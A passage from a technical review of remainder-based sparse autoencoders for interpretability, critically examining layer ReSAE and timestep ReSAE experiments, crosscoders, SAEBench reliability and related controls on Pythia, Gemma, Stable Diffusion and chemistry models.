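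Predicting from all earlier selected layers fixes the double counting but has drawbacks. In Pythia-1.4B, the regression for layer 18 would have 6,144 predictors instead of 2,048, which reduces the calibration data from about 244 tokens per coefficient to about 81. The predictors would also be strongly correlated, so a ridge penalty would have more influence on how the regression distributes weight among them. When researchers replace several layers, each prediction would include errors from all the earlier reconstructions, not just the last one.

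Regressing on all earlier layers is not necessarily more correct than regressing on layer 12 alone. If layer 12 made a concept linearly unreadable and later layers restored it, crediting only layer 6 hides the later layers' contribution. The larger regression suits a researcher who wants to know when a concept first appeared, while layer 12 alone suits one who wants to know what has changed since that layer.

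### Information from other tokens

Which layer gets the credit also depends on which token positions the prediction uses. Both ReSAE methods predict from the same position only, so whatever attention brings in from other tokens can count as new. For example, the Spanish and Portuguese words for "house" are both "casa", and only the neighbouring words show which language it is. If attention brings that information over at layer 7, "Portuguese" is new at this token in layer 8, even though the network already had it at other tokens. The feature from the opening example could be active for this reason alone.

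The prediction could also use other tokens, for example by including the average earlier-layer activation of the preceding tokens. This would probably remove properties that a whole passage shares, such as its language. It would remove less of a fact that attention picks out from one particular token, because attention selects its sources by their content and a fixed affine map cannot. The remainder would then hold less of the passage's general character and more of what attention selected. Yeung and colleagues mention a similar language-model method that predicts each activation from its context.

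Image generators have the same problem. If an object's outline shifts slightly between denoising steps, part of the outline could count as new at the neighbouring position.

Whether the prediction should include context depends on the claim. The same-token prediction is the right one for the claim "this token's activation first contains the language by layer 8." Testing the claim "the network first works out the language by layer 8" requires checking the other tokens, and that claim is false in the "casa" example.

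### Attribution without an order

Some methods avoid choosing an order altogether. An ordinary projection of $y$ onto $X_1$ finds the multiple of $X_1$ closest to $y$, which here is $1.8X_1$, and so includes what $X_1$ shares with $X_2$. An oblique projection onto $X_1$ along $X_2$ treats the two differently: it leaves $X_1$ unchanged and sends $X_2$ to zero. Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, give the formula, which in the notation of the regression section is

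$$P_1 = X_1\,(X_1^{\top}Q_2X_1)^{\dagger}\,X_1^{\top}Q_2, \qquad Q_2 = I - H_2$$

The dagger marks a pseudoinverse, which works like an ordinary inverse but sends to zero any direction that cannot be inverted. $Q_2$ removes whatever $X_2$ predicts, so the formula first computes the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell coefficient and then multiplies it by the original $X_1$. For $y = X_1 + X_2$, this gives $X_1$, and the projection onto $X_2$ along $X_1$ gives $X_2$. These pieces add up to $y$ whichever one the researcher calculates first.

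The two pieces each have a variance of 1, though, while $y$ has a variance of 3.6. The shared 1.6 belongs to neither piece, so the method gives contributions that don't depend on the order of the layers but doesn't fully divide the variance.

Oblique projections also become unstable when layers resemble each other. If one variable predicts a share $R^2$ of another's variance, the sampling variance of the coefficient is $1/(1-R^2)$ times what it would be for unrelated variables. That factor is about 2.8 at a correlation of 0.8, and 100 at the $R^2$ of 0.99 that Razzhigaev and colleagues found between many neighbouring layers. When layers are exact copies, the formula breaks down. In the example with layers 12 and 18, each projection sends the other layer to zero. Since both layers hold B, both projections return zero, and a concept that the network carries forward perfectly is credited to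 no layer.

Caicedo and colleagues designed their method for a model's inputs. They run the network with one input feature active at a time to measure what each contributes, and keep a separate leftover term for interactions. On a synthetic benchmark with known contributions, the method scored 0.989 out of 1, against 0.966 for a popular Shapley-based method. It is harder to apply to layers, because nobody can run a transformer with only layer 12 active. The method also needs an outcome to decompose, which an SAE doesn't have.

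### Claims that survive the choices

Some statements hold under every order. In the two-variable example, the total explained variance is always 3.6 and each variable's share is between 10% and 90%. The lower end is what a variable adds when it comes after the other, and the upper end is what it explains alone. Reporting both ends shows how much of a 90/10 split comes from the order. With layers, one should expect a wide range.

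When the prediction uses least squares without a penalty, adding predictors cannot increase the remainder's variance, apart from sampling error on new data. If layer 6 alone fully predicts a concept at layer 18, the concept does not count as new there under any set of earlier layers that includes layer 6. If part of a concept remains after predicting from every earlier layer and the surrounding tokens, it also remains after predicting from any subset of those predictors. Most concepts probably lie between these extremes, and for them a study should state which layers and tokens the prediction used.

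*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) is an example of how to report sensitivity to the choice of layer. Shi looks for a direction that distinguishes moral questions about rules from moral questions about consequences. In Qwen2.5-7B, a measure of how well the direction separates the two peaks at layer 10 of 28. Shi then tests whether the direction can be read at other layers and, separately, whether it affects answers there. In two other models, its correlation with the type of question exceeded 0.85 at nearly every layer. In Qwen, adding the layer-10 direction to the activations at any layer from 6 to 15 changed the answers in the expected way. Shi therefore attributes the effect to a ten-layer region, which is safer than naming layer 10, but only those ten layers were tested, so the effect may extend beyond them. Shi did not subtract earlier layers, so the results don't show where the distinction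 was new.

A similar check for remainders could plot a curve across earlier layers instead of relying on a single one. The researcher fixes one direction at a late layer, such as a feature's direction at layer 18, and measures each activation's strength along it. For each earlier layer, they fit an affine prediction of that strength and plot the share of variance it leaves unexplained on held-out text. In the complaints example, the curve is 75% at layer 6 and reaches zero by layer 12. For a concept that fades and returns, the curve starts low, rises in the middle and falls again.

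Each point on the curve needs one regression with a single outcome, so the researcher can include every layer without training another SAE. Repeating the regressions with the surrounding tokens as extra predictors would show how much of the concept had only moved from one token to another.

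## Language-model dictionaries trained on remainders, compared with ordinary ones

Poduval and colleagues trained remainder SAEs and ordinary SAEs on the same layers of two language models. The remainder SAEs rebuild less of each activation, but the models usually predict text better when they run on those reconstructions than on the ordinary ones. They take this as evidence that the remainder SAEs have learned more of what the model computes. However, the remainder SAEs could also use more features at every layer after the first, which could explain some of the advantage.

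### The method and the experiments

Layer ReSAE subtracts the average activation at the first selected layer. At each later selected layer, it subtracts an affine prediction made from the previous selected layer. It then divides each layer's vectors by their root-mean-square size to give the layers a similar scale, and trains a separate BatchTopK SAE on each layer. A BatchTopK SAE keeps the strongest entries across a whole batch of tokens, so that about $k$ are active per token.

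To rebuild the activations, the method starts at the first selected layer and works forward:

$$\hat h_1 = \mu_1 + d_1, \qquad \hat h_{m+1} = W_m\hat h_m + c_m + d_{m+1}$$

Here $m$ indexes the selected layers, $\mu_1$ is the average activation at the first of these layers, and $d_m$ is the output of the $m$-th SAE's decoder, scaled back to its original size. Each prediction uses the previous reconstruction instead of the true activation, so everything in $\hat h$ except the constants has passed through a sparse code.

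| | Pythia-1.4B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 24 | 42 |
| Selected layers | 0, 6, 12 and 18 | Every fourth, sixth or eighth layer from 2 to 26 |
| Active features per SAE ($k$) | 40, 80, 160 or 320 | 160 |

Every dictionary has 65,536 features, and each SAE was trained on 500 million tokens of general text. The ordinary SAEs are also BatchTopK, but were trained on the full activations. Poduval and colleagues report no error bars or repeat runs with different random seeds.

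### Reconstruction and overlap

On Pythia, layer ReSAE explained between 78.0% and 86.4% of the original variance, depending on $k$, while ordinary SAEs explained between 82.3% and 90.2%. Layer ReSAE explained between 69.6% and 83.2% of the remainder's own variance. Poduval and colleagues expected this, because subtracting the prediction removes the part of the activation that is easiest to rebuild.

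Features overlap less in the remainder dictionaries than in the ordinary ones. Poduval and colleagues measure overlap by finding the largest cosine between each feature's direction and any other's, then averaging over features. Layer ReSAE scored lower at every $k$, with the biggest difference at $k = 80$ (0.189 against 0.222).

That difference is small. With 65,536 random directions in 2,048 dimensions, the score would be roughly 0.1, so the typical feature has no near-duplicate in either kind of dictionary. The average could still hide a minority of near-duplicates. The paper does not specify whether it compares features within one layer's dictionary or across layers. Only overlap across layers would show that ordinary SAEs learn the same carried-forward concept repeatedly.

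### Replacing several layers at once

The main evidence for layer ReSAE comes from replacing activations with their reconstructions and measuring the model's cross entropy. Cross entropy is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. Unmodified Pythia scores 2.260, which corresponds to a typical probability of 10.4%.

In the teacher-forced version of the test, every SAE receives activations from an unmodified run. Layer ReSAE did better than ordinary SAEs at every $k$. At $k = 320$ its cross entropy was 2.398, which corresponds to a typical probability of 9.1% for the correct next token.

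Poduval and colleagues replace all four layers in this test, but the result depends only on how well each method reconstructs layer 18. Layers after 18 receive information from earlier layers only through the residual stream. If they overwrite layer 18 at every token with a reconstruction from a clean run, their changes at layers 0, 6 and 12 never reach the output.

At that layer, the two methods don't have the same number of features available. Substituting each step of the recursion into the next gives

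$$\hat h_4 = d_4 + W_3d_3 + W_3W_2d_2 + W_3W_2W_1d_1 + \text{constant}$$

Each $d$ is a sum of about $k$ features from a different dictionary. For $k = 40$, the number of features that contribute to each reconstruction is about:

| Layer of Pythia | Ordinary SAE | Layer ReSAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 6 | 40 | 80 |
| 12 | 40 | 120 |
| 18 | 40 | 160 |

The difference is larger on Gemma. With seven selected layers and $k = 160$, the last reconstruction can use up to 1,120 features, compared with 160 for an ordinary SAE.

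This comparison is fair for describing Pythia's four layers together, since both methods use $4k$ features in total. It is not fair for judging which dictionary represents layer 18 better, because layer ReSAE uses more features there. Those extra features probably help less than the same number chosen for layer 18 would, since they were trained to reconstruct other layers. A fairer test at layer 18 would compare layer ReSAE at $k = 40$ with an ordinary SAE at $k = 160$, or $k = 80$ with $k = 320$. Poduval and colleagues trained SAEs at all these settings but discuss only comparisons at equal $k$.

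The online version of the test makes the replacements in order during a single run, so each later SAE receives activations already changed by earlier replacements. On Pythia, ordinary SAEs did better at the smallest values of $k$, but layer ReSAE did better at $k = 160$ and $k = 320$. Poduval and colleagues suggest that with too few active features, the chain of predictions cannot recover what an earlier SAE failed to encode.

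On Gemma, layer ReSAE did better than ordinary SAEs in both versions and at every spacing. In the online version, it raised cross entropy by 0.743 to 1.093, while ordinary SAEs raised it by 1.591 to 2.371. This is a large improvement, but the model still works badly. An increase of 0.743 divides the typical probability of the correct token by 2.1, and an increase of 2.371 divides it by 10.7. Under teacher forcing, layer ReSAE raised cross entropy by only 0.026 to 0.058. Poduval and colleagues tested Gemma only at $k = 160$, so ordinary SAEs might still do better at lower budgets, as they did on Pythia.

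Layer ReSAE's online advantage could come from how the replacement works rather than from what its features mean. An ordinary SAE at layer 12 has to encode the whole activation, including everything the layer-6 SAE already encoded, and loses some of it each time. Layer ReSAE passes the earlier reconstruction through the fitted map and encodes only the difference between the result and the layer-12 activation. This helps a researcher who wants to intervene at several layers, but it doesn't show that the features are easier to interpret or that the model first computes them at that layer.

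### Whether the damage adds up

Poduval and colleagues also introduce a measure called overinteraction. It is the increase in cross entropy from replacing several layers together, minus the sum of the increases from replacing each one alone:

$$\text{OI}(S) = \Delta_S - \sum_{\ell\in S}\Delta_{\{\ell\}}$$

For example, if replacing each of four layers alone degrades performance by 0.5, and replacing all four degrades it by 1.4, overinteraction is $1.4 - 2.0 = -0.6$. On Pythia, overinteraction was strongly negative for ordinary SAEs, especially at low $k$, and much closer to zero for layer ReSAE from $k = 80$ up. Poduval and colleagues conclude that the combined effect of replacing remainder layers is easier to predict from single-layer results.

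A negative value means that replacing the layers together does less damage than expected from the single-layer results, which is not bad in itself. This could easily happen with ordinary SAEs, because if the layer-6 SAE has already dropped a detail, the layer-12 SAE does no further harm by dropping it again.

Overinteraction also depends on how large the losses are. If every loss in the example were half as large, it would be −0.3 instead of −0.6, even though the layers would interact in the same way. Dividing the joint loss by the sum of the single-layer losses would remove this dependence.

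The single-layer losses are also ambiguous. To replace only layer 12, layer ReSAE needs a prediction from layer 6, and the paper does not specify whether that prediction uses the true layer-6 activation or a reconstruction. If it uses the true activation, some information would bypass the sparse codes, which would lower the single-layer loss and raise overinteraction.

### Reading and removing concepts

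Poduval and colleagues also evaluate the features with SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs. Sparse probing measures how well a classifier can identify a property, such as a person's profession or a text's language, from only a few features. Layer ReSAE did better in both models:

| Features the classifier may use | Model | Ordinary SAE | Layer ReSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Pythia, $k = 40$ | 0.849 | 0.879 |
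| 1 | Gemma, every fourth layer | 0.786 | 0.840 |
| 2 | Gemma, every fourth layer | 0.817 | 0.859 |
| 5 | Gemma, every fourth layer | 0.865 | 0.901 |

On Pythia, the difference had nearly disappeared by $k = 320$.

These gains probably exceed the test's noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each SAEBench test five times on a single SAE to measure how much scores vary by chance. A difference between two single runs needed to be at least 0.035 to be reliable when the classifier used one feature, and 0.012 when it used five. The gains in the table are larger, but Chanin's thresholds come from a single-layer SAE on a smaller Gemma model and don't account for randomness in SAE training. When Chanin trained four similar SAE designs with three random seeds each, a different design scored best on one-feature probing for each seed.

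Similar gains can occur without predicting one layer from another. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, rotated and rescaled a single layer's activations to make the coordinates uncorrelated and equal in variance. For SAEs that keep the $k$ largest entries, one-feature probing accuracy rose from 0.754 to 0.809 and explained variance fell from 0.837 to 0.794. Both changes are close in size to those from layer ReSAE. Subtracting a prediction also reduces the variance of the strongest shared directions, so layer ReSAE's probing gains may come from evening out the variance rather than from removing inherited information. But whitening can't explain the cross-entropy results, because it made the model's predictions slightly worse.

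Two further tests remove features and measure the effect on classifiers trained on the model's activations. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) starts with one classifier for each class, such as nurse or professor, and removes the features most closely associated with one class. The score is the drop in accuracy of that class's classifier minus the average drop for the other classifiers, so a high score means that the removed features were specific to the class.

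Poduval and colleagues removed either $n$ features in total or $n$ at every selected layer. When they removed $n$ at every selected layer, layer ReSAE scored higher than ordinary SAEs on Pythia up to $k = 160$ and about the same at $k = 320$. On Gemma, layer ReSAE scored 0.252 and ordinary SAEs scored 0.220. When they removed $n$ features in total, the Gemma scores were 0.118 for layer ReSAE and 0.121 for ordinary SAEs.

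Spurious correlation removal (SCR) begins with a classifier trained on biased data, for instance data in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. The classifier learns to rely on gender as well as profession. The researchers then remove the features associated with gender and test the classifier on balanced data. As *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains, a score of 1 means that the removal restored all the accuracy lost to the bias, and 0 means that it restored none. A negative score means that the removal made the classifier worse. The Pythia scores were:

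| SAE and features removed | $k = 40$ | $k = 80$ | $k = 160$ | $k = 320$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, $n$ in total | 0.035 | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.011 |
| Layer ReSAE, $n$ in total | 0.032 | 0.002 | −0.022 | −0.007 |
| Ordinary, $n$ per layer | 0.028 | 0.007 | −0.013 | −0.043 |
| Layer ReSAE, $n$ per layer | −0.012 | −0.040 | −0.124 | −0.077 |

Ordinary SAEs did better in all eight comparisons. But these comparisons come from only four pairs of trained models, and if the methods were equally good, one of them would still do better in all four pairs about one time in eight. Both methods also scored close to zero, whereas Chanin measured 0.174 to 0.351 for a standard SAE on Gemma-2-2B, so neither kind of dictionary was much use for this task on Pythia.

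If layer ReSAE really is worse at SCR, its fitted maps could be the cause. As in the complaints example, a map carries forward a concept along with part of whatever often occurs with it. If gender and profession are correlated in the calibration text, removing a gender feature at layer 6 may also remove part of what the reconstruction holds about profession at layers 12 and 18. SCR penalises this kind of side effect. Poduval and colleagues suggest more generally that removing remainder features at several layers can also remove useful information. Removing features only at the last selected layer could test the role of the maps.

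The TPP and SCR results are probably weak evidence, whichever kind of dictionary they favor. On artificial data with known features, Chanin found that TPP scores at the usual setting were unrelated to how well an SAE had recovered those features. A perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Scores on both tests could also fall with more training. Chanin recommends against using either test.

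### What the model does and what it transmits

Poduval and colleagues argue that the combination of lower explained variance and better cross entropy is a sign that the features represent "what the model does and not … what it passively transmits". The results support the weaker claim that layer ReSAE's errors tend to fall in directions that matter less for predicting the next token.

The main problem with the stronger reading is that Poduval and colleagues measure cross entropy on the whole reconstruction, including everything the fitted maps carry forward, so a better score could come from those inherited parts. To isolate the new features' contribution, one could replace layer 18 with the prediction $W_3\hat h_3 + c_3$ alone, then add the new features back and measure how much cross entropy improves.

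It is also hard to separate what a layer does from what it transmits. A model can use early information in its output only if later layers pass it on. The remainder also leaves out some of what a layer does, such as doubling a concept on every token.

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to preserve a model's predictions doesn't guarantee better features. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) further trained existing SAEs partly to keep the model's output unchanged, and found mixed effects on SAEBench, with large improvements on some tests for one type of SAE.

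Another, simpler reason explained variance and cross entropy can diverge is that a single direction can hold most of the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that about 96% of the variance in the middle layer of Pythia-1.4B lies along one direction, because a few coordinates take extremely large values on certain tokens. An SAE can get a high explained variance by reconstructing this direction well and everything else badly. On the affected tokens, about 63 of the 64 active features in ordinary SAEs had directions at least partly aligned with it.

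Delisle and Tan removed this direction before training and added it back exactly afterward. With the same number of active features, the resulting SAEs disturbed the model's predictions up to 44% less. Layer ReSAE may have a similar effect by accident, because an affine map from layer 6 should be able to predict a direction that persists through layers 12 and 18.

There are two reasons to doubt that this explains most of the advantage. First, ordinary SAEs explained only 82% to 90% of the variance in Poduval and colleagues' Pythia experiments, which is surprisingly low if one easily rebuilt direction held 96% of it. That direction may have held less of the variance in their activations, since its share can depend on details such as whether researchers include the first token of each text. Second, the direction holds only 70% of the variance in Gemma-2-9B, yet layer ReSAE had its clearest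 advantage on that model.

Delisle and Tan also controlled for the one extra number per token used to add the direction back. They retrained their SAEs with 63 active features instead of 64, and 68% to 80% of the improvement in reconstruction remained in Pythia-1.4B and two other models. Layer ReSAE needs the same kind of check, but the adjustment would be much larger.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder deals with repetition across layers in a different way. Instead of subtracting what an earlier layer predicts, it learns one dictionary for all the layers together. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, define the basic version as

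$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W_{\text{enc}}^l h_l + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat h_l = W_{\text{dec}}^l f + b_{\text{dec}}^l$$

A crosscoder's encoder combines the activations $h_l$ from every layer into one sparse code $f$, using a ReLU to set negative values to zero. Each layer's decoder rebuilds that layer's activations from $f$. A feature therefore has one strength on each token but a separate direction at every layer. A concept that persists through ten layers needs only one crosscoder feature, whereas separate SAEs for each layer might need ten.

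In the complaints example, a crosscoder can have one feature for harsh words and another for complaints, each active at full strength whenever its concept is present. Unlike layer ReSAE, it avoids the repetition without changing the second feature's meaning from "complaint" to "unexpected complaint". But because the encoder reads every layer at once, a feature's activity doesn't show which layer the concept came from.

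Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model. It reached a much lower training loss than separate SAEs with the same total number of features, but at large budgets it needed about twice as much computation to reach a given loss. This contradicts Poduval and colleagues' suggestion that crosscoders are still prone to redundancy because they use activations with nothing subtracted.

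Most crosscoder features were strongest at one layer and faded gradually on either side. Their directions often changed from layer to layer, even where the features stayed strong, which suggested to Lindsey and colleagues that the model does not just relay them. If the change were the same on every token, a fitted map in layer ReSAE could account for much of it, and the method would then treat the feature as inherited.

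Some variants come closer to showing where a concept originates. In one, each feature reads from a single layer and helps rebuild that layer and all later ones. In another, features read the residual stream just before a feed-forward network and rebuild both that input and the network's output. Lindsey and colleagues found three groups of features: those in the input only, those in the output only (which they call "newly computed"), and those in both. One newly computed feature responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and received input from features for the individual words. The second design identifies features that one component adds, whereas a remainder between layers 6 and 12 combines the effects of several layers of attention and feed-forward networks.

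Researchers can be misled if they judge a crosscoder feature's location from its decoder weights. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained crosscoders on eight layers at a time. To test which layers each feature depended on, they set one layer's activation to zero at the crosscoder's input and measured how much the feature's strength changed. The average feature depended on only about two layers, although the decoder weights were spread almost evenly over all eight.

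On Pythia-1.4B, standard crosscoders also did worse than separate SAEs at sparse probing, with an average F1 of 47.0 against 64.6. Demou and colleagues raised the crosscoders' score to 78.4 by making the layers share parameters. When they also hid random layers during training, features depended on more layers, but the score fell to 71.2. They trained each model only once and used different layers, dictionary sizes and scoring from Poduval and colleagues, so these results don't show whether layer ReSAE or a crosscoder is better.

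Another option is to train a single ordinary SAE on every layer's activations, treating each layer as a separate example. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) did this in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* and found that, on any one token, a feature was often active at only a single layer, which differed from token to token. They had expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on. If the layer at which a model first computes a concept also varies by token, there may be no single layer where the concept is new. A concept that the model computes by layer 5 on some tokens and only at layer 11 on others could then appear in both the layer-6 and the layer-12 remainder dictionaries.

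### Checks on features and their layers

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication or detailed critique of layer ReSAE. *ScopeSAE* (2026), a later method for finding features across layers, does not include layer ReSAE among its baselines, which are a crosscoder and RouteSAE, another multi-layer method.

Training each dictionary several times with different random seeds would be a good first step. In Delisle and Tan's experiments on the middle layer of Pythia-1.4B, only about 10% of an ordinary SAE's 50 most important features reappeared when they retrained it with a different seed. Removing the dominant direction raised this to over 70%. Nobody has published the same comparison for remainder features, so it is unclear whether a feature that seems new at layer 12 would reappear after retraining.

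Poduval and colleagues also don't report what individual features respond to. They list tests of whether features for a word's first letter split into several or get absorbed into others, but give no results. Without descriptions, we can't tell whether the features represent ordinary concepts or only unexpected instances of those concepts, and either kind could score well on probing.

The experiments always predict a later layer from an earlier one. A useful control would predict layer 6 from layer 12 and train an SAE on what is left at layer 6. If the overlap and probing scores improved just as much, the gains would come from removing shared variance, not from isolating what later layers add. A second control would remove the same amount of variance from directions that the earlier layer does not predict.

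High similarity between layers is not enough to justify the interpretation either. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compares trained models with a null baseline and attributes much of the redundancy between layers to the architecture. An affine map could therefore explain a lot of the variance between two layers without revealing much about which concepts the model has learned to carry forward.

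For claims about layers, the most important missing check is whether remainder features first appear where the model computes them. The method in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) could help. It compares a feature in one layer's residual stream with the most similar direction in three other dictionaries, one each for the previous layer's residual stream, the attention output and the feed-forward output. A match only with the previous layer suggests that the model carried the feature forward, while a match only with attention or the feed-forward network suggests that the layer created it. The method then tests whether removing the matching feature switches off the later one.

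In Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that Laptev and colleagues traced to the previous layer rose from about layer 16 onward, while the share traced to feed-forward networks fell after layer 18. If layer ReSAE isolates new information, its features at layer 12 of Pythia should match the outputs of components between layers 6 and 12 more often than they match features already present at layer 6. The matching compares only directions, so it could help locate where the model writes a feature, but not decide what to call it.

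## Tests in which the right answer is known beforehand

Nobody knows at which layers Pythia-1.4B computes its concepts, so researchers can't score layer ReSAE against a known answer. In other settings they can control the answer themselves by changing a model's input at a chosen moment, subtracting a quantity they have measured directly, or labeling data by running a program instead of asking people.

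### A prompt that changes partway through

Yeung and colleagues tested timestep ReSAE on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which turns a text prompt into an image in 50 denoising steps. They generated 50,000 images from captions and, at six evenly spaced steps, recorded the activations of one layer in the middle of the network, where information from the prompt enters. The layer divides the image into an 8-by-8 grid and computes 1,280 numbers for each position.

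They fitted a separate ridge regression for each of the 64 positions at each of the five transitions between recorded steps. Each regression has about 39 images per coefficient, and the penalty is so small that shrinkage should leave almost no carried-forward content in the remainders. These regressions predict the later steps better than repeating the previous activation does.

They then trained one SAE on the remainders and an ordinary one on the unsubtracted activations. Each had 3,840 features, with about 50 active for any six-step sequence. The remainder SAE explained more of the variance of the remainders than the ordinary SAE did (31% versus 18%) but less of the variance of the activations (47% versus 58%), as their change-of-metric result predicts.

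Yeung and colleagues also measured how each feature's effect spreads over the five transitions. In timestep ReSAE, 64% of features had at least three fifths of their effect on a single transition, against 4% in the ordinary SAE. This measure counts only the part of a feature's direction that departs from the fitted maps, which is also what ReSAE trains on. An ordinary feature could score well if it entered at one transition and then followed the maps exactly, but any small departure at a later step would count against it. When they used plain differences between steps instead of the maps, the figures were 59% and 37%, a gap little more than a third as large.

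A feature can be concentrated at one step without responding to anything that happened there. One test of whether features do respond used 290 pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a cat in one and a tiger in the other. For each pair, five images were generated from the same starting noise. One used the first prompt throughout, and the other four switched to the second prompt about a fifth, two fifths, three fifths or four fifths of the way through, giving 1,160 switched images. A linear classifier was then trained to identify the step of the switch from the changes in feature strength between each switched image and the original, averaged over the edited object. Random guessing among the four steps would score 0.25.

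| What the classifier receives | Timestep ReSAE | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in all features | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| The same changes, scaled to equal total size | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Changes in the five most informative features | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The second row matters because an early switch changes the image more than a late one, so the total size of the change is already a clue. Without that clue, the ordinary SAE does hardly better than guessing.

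The ordinary SAE's score of 0.31 is oddly low, though, because a classifier given only the total size of that SAE's changes, a single number, scored 0.41. The SAE's features therefore hold more information about timing than the first row suggests, and the fairest comparison is probably between each SAE's best result, 0.54 against 0.41.

The two images are identical until the prompt changes, so the switch can also be found exactly by taking the first recorded step at which their activations differ. The experiment therefore tests how much of this information survives in about 50 active features in a form that a linear classifier can use. Such a classifier reached an accuracy of only 0.60 even when given the differences between the full activations.

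Results also varied with dictionary size. With 1,920 features, ReSAE scored 0.51 against 0.32, but with 15,360 the scores were 0.35 and 0.33, too close to separate. The gap may have shrunk because the classifier had only 1,160 examples to learn so many weights from. When the classifier used only five features, ReSAE kept a clear lead even with the largest dictionary. Still, that dictionary has only twice as many features as its input has numbers, while layer ReSAE's dictionaries for Pythia have 32 times as many.

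### Tracing the change to particular features

Yeung and colleagues also tried to locate the switch without training a classifier. They took the five features that changed most, added up their spreads over the transitions, weighting each feature by how much it had changed, and picked the first transition at which the total reached half its maximum. Timestep ReSAE was right in 60% of cases and the ordinary SAE in 25%. The ordinary SAE's result was no better than guessing, because it placed 98% to 99% of switches at the first transition, regardless of when they happened.

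The 60% is probably too high. With plain differences in place of the fitted maps, it falls to 46%. The analysis specified in advance took its five features and their weights from the classifier, and with it ReSAE was right in 36% of cases, against 25% for the ordinary SAE. As a control, images were generated from the second prompt throughout, so that the whole difference was present from the start, and ReSAE placed 260 of the 290 at the first transition. That rules out a general bias toward late answers, but the ordinary SAE would presumably pass the same control, since it places nearly every case at the first transition.

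Yeung and colleagues located the switch better when they trained a separate SAE on each step's remainders. The classifier then scored 0.63 with all features, because each feature belongs to one step and its activity already indicates when something changed. With five features, the two designs scored about the same (0.42 and 0.40). The researchers prefer the single SAE because it lets them follow one feature through the whole process.

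The separate design is the closer match for claims about layers, since layer ReSAE also trains one SAE per layer. Comparing it with separate ordinary SAEs would show how much of the 0.63 comes from the subtraction and how much from the separate dictionaries, but no result is reported for how well those SAEs locate the switch. The nearest result is a score of 0.35 for a single dictionary applied to each step's unsubtracted activations in turn. That suggests the subtraction helps, although this dictionary also differs in using the same directions at every step.

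Features can locate a change without identifying what kind of change it is. When Yeung and colleagues used five features to predict which of nine kinds of edit a prompt pair involved, timestep ReSAE scored 0.51 and the ordinary SAE 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. They leave open whether the features play a causal role, and note that they trained one model of each kind, on one layer and one denoising schedule.

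They repeated the switch experiment on a Diffusion Transformer, an image generator that takes a class of object instead of a prompt. They switched the class at one of three steps and compared ReSAE with an SAE that all steps share and whose encoder also receives the step number. With five features, the comparison they had chosen in advance, ReSAE scored 0.62 and the other SAE 0.54, where guessing scores 0.33. But the size of the change alone scored much higher, at about 0.85 for ReSAE and 0.90 for the other SAE. Once they removed the size of the change, the five-feature scores were level. With all features, ReSAE scored much higher than the other SAE whether or not the size was removed.

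The second model also gives a rare check on the overfitting formula from the section on estimated predictions. Yeung and colleagues had only 10,000 training images here, and each activation has 1,152 numbers. By the formula, a separate map for each position should leave about 78% as much variance unexplained on the training images as on new ones. These maps explained 40% of the variance on new images, so they should have explained about 53% on the training images, a gap of 13 percentage points. The measured gap was also about 13 points. A single map for all positions did slightly better on new images, explaining 43% of the variance, so Yeung and colleagues used that instead.

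### Denoising steps and layers

These experiments are limited in what they can show about layers, because a denoising step differs from a layer. At each step, the whole network runs again on a slightly cleaner image, and the recorded layer never receives its own previous activation. Its activations are similar from step to step because the image and the prompt have hardly changed. The predictable part that the regression removes is therefore largely the result of repeating nearly the same computation, whereas between the layers of a language model, the same regression removes largely content carried forward from earlier layers.

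The switch also adds information from outside, whereas a claim about a layer usually concerns something the network works out from information it already has. A model might build up such a concept gradually over many layers, with no single point for a method to find. Even in the image generator, only the first effect of the switch has a known time, because the new prompt influences every later step and keeps causing new changes.

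A closer test of layer ReSAE would introduce a change at a known layer. For instance, researchers could copy an activation from another text into layer 9 of Pythia and compare the features with and without the copied activation. Nothing at layer 6 can change. Ordinary features should change at both layer 12 and layer 18, because the residual stream carries the new content forward. If the subtraction works as intended, remainder features should change a lot at layer 12 and much less at layer 18.

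### Removing a quantity that the researcher has measured

The prediction can also come from something simpler than an earlier activation. Chemists use neural networks to predict a molecule's properties from its atoms and their positions. Most properties depend on both composition (which elements the molecule contains and in what proportions) and geometry (how its atoms are arranged). Steier (*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, 2026) asks how much geometry a linear probe can read from an activation after the part predictable from composition has been removed.

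Compositional Probe Decomposition describes a molecule's composition with six numbers: the fractions of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen and fluorine atoms, and the total number of atoms. Steier uses least squares to predict the activation from these numbers, then trains a ridge probe to predict a chemical property from the remainder. Steier fits the least-squares model on the training molecules only and applies it unchanged to the test molecules.

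Steier applied this to ten models and 2,000 small organic molecules. The main property was the HOMO–LUMO gap, the energy difference between two of a molecule's electron orbitals. The six composition numbers alone explain 39% of its variance. Probes on the remainders explained between 8% and 53% of the total variance, depending mostly on what the model had learned to predict. An earlier version of the paper reported 78% for one model, which was later corrected to 36%. The earlier score came from subtracting composition from the property but not from the activation, a mix-up described in the regression section.

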